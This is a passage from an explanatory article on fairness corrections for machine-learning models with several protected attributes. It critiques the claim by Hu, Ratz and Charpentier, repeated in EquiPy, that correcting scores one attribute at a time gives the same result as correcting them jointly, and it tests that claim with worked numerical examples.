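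The hiring example is just as much of a problem for methods that work during training. A common approach adds a penalty to the training objective:

prediction error + λ × dependence between predictions and protected attributes.

The user chooses λ, and a higher value puts more weight on fairness. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, measure dependence with *distance covariance*. It compares pairs of people and asks whether those who differ more in their attributes also differ more in their predictions. Its square is

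E[|Y − Y′| |S − S′|] + E|Y − Y′| E|S − S′| − 2E[|Y − Y′| |S − S″|],

where Y is a person's prediction, S is their attributes, and the primes mark other people drawn at random. With unlimited data, it is zero only if predictions and attributes are completely independent.

In the hiring example, the squared distance covariance is 0 for gender and 0 for race, so a penalty that adds the two would leave the software unchanged. If S contains both attributes, coded as +1 or −1, the three terms are 1, 0.854 and −1.707, which add up to 0.146. The joint penalty therefore detects the pattern, and training can reduce it.

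Lee and colleagues note that the one-way rule for group means also holds for whole distributions of predictions. Their joint penalty also accepts continuous attributes, so a user can include age without dividing people into age bands. It compares every pair of people, so doubling the data roughly quadruples the computation.

In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the joint penalty made predicted reoffending rates similar across all combinations of gender and ethnicity. The comparison favoured the joint penalty, because the alternative penalised only the difference between white and other defendants. A fairer test would have used separate penalties for gender and for ethnicity, with every ethnicity included.

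### Correcting scores in sequence

*A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) makes the strongest case for treating attributes one at a time. Its method corrects a model's scores after training, and the paper states that sequential treatment gives the same results as joint treatment, whatever the order of the attributes. If so, debiasing would not require forming joint groups.

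For a single attribute, the correction keeps each person's rank within their group and changes the score that goes with the rank. Suppose half of the applicants are women, the median score is 40 for women and 60 for men. A woman at the women's median and a man at the men's median both receive 50. In general, someone in group a receives

new score = Σ p_b × Q_b(F_a(old score)).

F_a turns the old score into a rank between 0 and 1 within the person's own group. Q_b gives the score at that rank in group b, and p_b is that group's share of the population. After the correction, all groups have the same distribution of scores, called a *Wasserstein barycentre*. Of all the distributions the groups could share, this one requires the smallest average squared change in scores, so the correction reduces accuracy as little as possible.

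Joint correction uses the same formula with cells as the groups. Sequential correction applies the formula to one attribute, then applies it to the resulting scores for the next attribute.

Hu and colleagues prefer correcting protected attributes in sequence to combining them into one. A combined attribute gives similar weight to everything in it, while separate steps let a user correct one attribute fully and another partly. The user can also see what each correction does and give priority to the attribute that matters most.

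In an example using predicted incomes, correcting for race alone lowered the predictions for white women, who might object to a reform that began with race. Adding a correction for gender about a sixth as strong as the one for race would keep women's average prediction unchanged in the meantime.

The claim that both routes lead to the same scores relies on the fact that the average of four equal cells is the average of two averages, one for the white cells and one for the Black cells. At any rank, a barycentre of one-dimensional scores is an ordinary average, so the same holds for whole distributions. Hu and colleagues note that this property fails in several dimensions, so their result would not extend to embeddings.

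#### Testing the claim

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The scores of white men and Black women are spread evenly between 50 and 100, and the scores of white women and Black men are spread evenly between 0 and 50.

| | Original scores | After separate steps for gender and race | After joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50–100 | 50–100 | 25–75 |
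| White women | 0–50 | 0–50 | 25–75 |
| Black men | 0–50 | 0–50 | 25–75 |
| Black women | 50–100 | 50–100 | 25–75 |

Half of all men score between 0 and 50 and half between 50 and 100, so men's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, as are women's. A white man who scores 80 ranks at 0.8 among men, and a woman at that rank also scores 80, so the gender step leaves his score at 80. For the same reason, the race step doesn't change it either.

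But his rank within his own cell is only 0.6. People with that rank score 80 in two cells and 30 in the other two, so joint correction moves him to 55. The separate steps instead leave the gap between cells unchanged.

The example also contradicts a related theorem in the paper. Hu and colleagues measure total unfairness by adding up the unfairness on each attribute, and state that joint correction is the most accurate way to bring the total to zero. In the example, the total is already zero, but joint correction still moves every score by 25 points. If the original scores were the best possible predictions, this can only reduce accuracy.

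The order of the steps can also matter if the attributes are associated. For example, a group might have 300 white men, 100 Black men, 200 white women and 200 Black women. Men's and women's scores are each spread evenly from 0 to 100, with Black men holding the lowest quarter of the men's scores and Black women the lowest half of the women's. A gender step, which ranks people within their gender, changes nothing because the two distributions already match. A race step then ranks people within their race, where men score lower on average than women, so the average man ends at the 41st percentile and the average woman at the 59th. This gender gap does not occur if the gender step comes last.

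#### What the proof shows

The proof in the paper's supplement uses a different procedure from the formula for each step. It averages the distributions of men and women *within each race*, then averages the races. In the first example, the first step moves white men, white women, Black men and Black women all to 25–75, so the second step changes nothing and the result matches joint correction.

The theorem therefore holds when each step takes the remaining attributes into account, but not when each step uses one attribute at a time. The correct version keeps the three advantages that Hu and colleagues list, since a user can still follow and adjust each step. But its first step needs the distribution of scores in every cell, so it requires the same data as joint correction, and Hu and colleagues' claim that the sequence eases the problem of sparse data does not apply to it.

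#### The experiments

Hu and colleagues tested the method on census records of 600,041 people in ten US states. The table shows the results for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with corrections for gender and race. Fairlearn is a widely used software package that applies fairness limits during training.

| | Uncorrected | Sequential correction | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.753 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
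| Unfairness, summed over attributes | 0.354 | 0.009 | 0.207 |
| Seconds of computing | – | 11 | 355 |

The method is fast and almost eliminates unfairness on the two attributes, but it slightly reduces performance. The results don't show whether unfairness remains in the cells, because the measure calculates unfairness separately for gender and race, then adds the two. It would also give zero in the first example. Hu and colleagues did not run the joint correction for comparison, although the smallest cell would have had roughly 30,000 people, more than enough to estimate its distribution. In their artificial data, each attribute adds a fixed amount to the outcome, so there was no interaction that the method could miss.

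#### Later versions

No correction of the claim seems to have appeared. Hu and colleagues repeated it in the version published in 2024. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) implements the method as a software package and again states that the order makes no difference. Its formula for each step uses one attribute at a time, so a user who entered the scores from the first example would get them back unchanged, with an unfairness of zero.

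Fernandes Machado and colleagues avoid combining the attributes into one because the resulting small groups make the estimates less reliable. This is a valid reason to accept a weaker form of fairness, but it conflicts with the claim that combining the attributes and keeping them separate lead to the same result.

*Ensuring Reliable and Transparent Algorithmic Fairness Through Optimal Transport and Uncertainty Quantification*, a short summary of doctoral research, comes closest to a clarification. Fernandes Machado writes there that EquiPy treats each attribute in turn, "as opposed to enforcing intersectional fairness". That description fits the formula. Users can still equalise the cells with EquiPy by combining gender and race into a single attribute and running the correction once, provided every cell has enough people.
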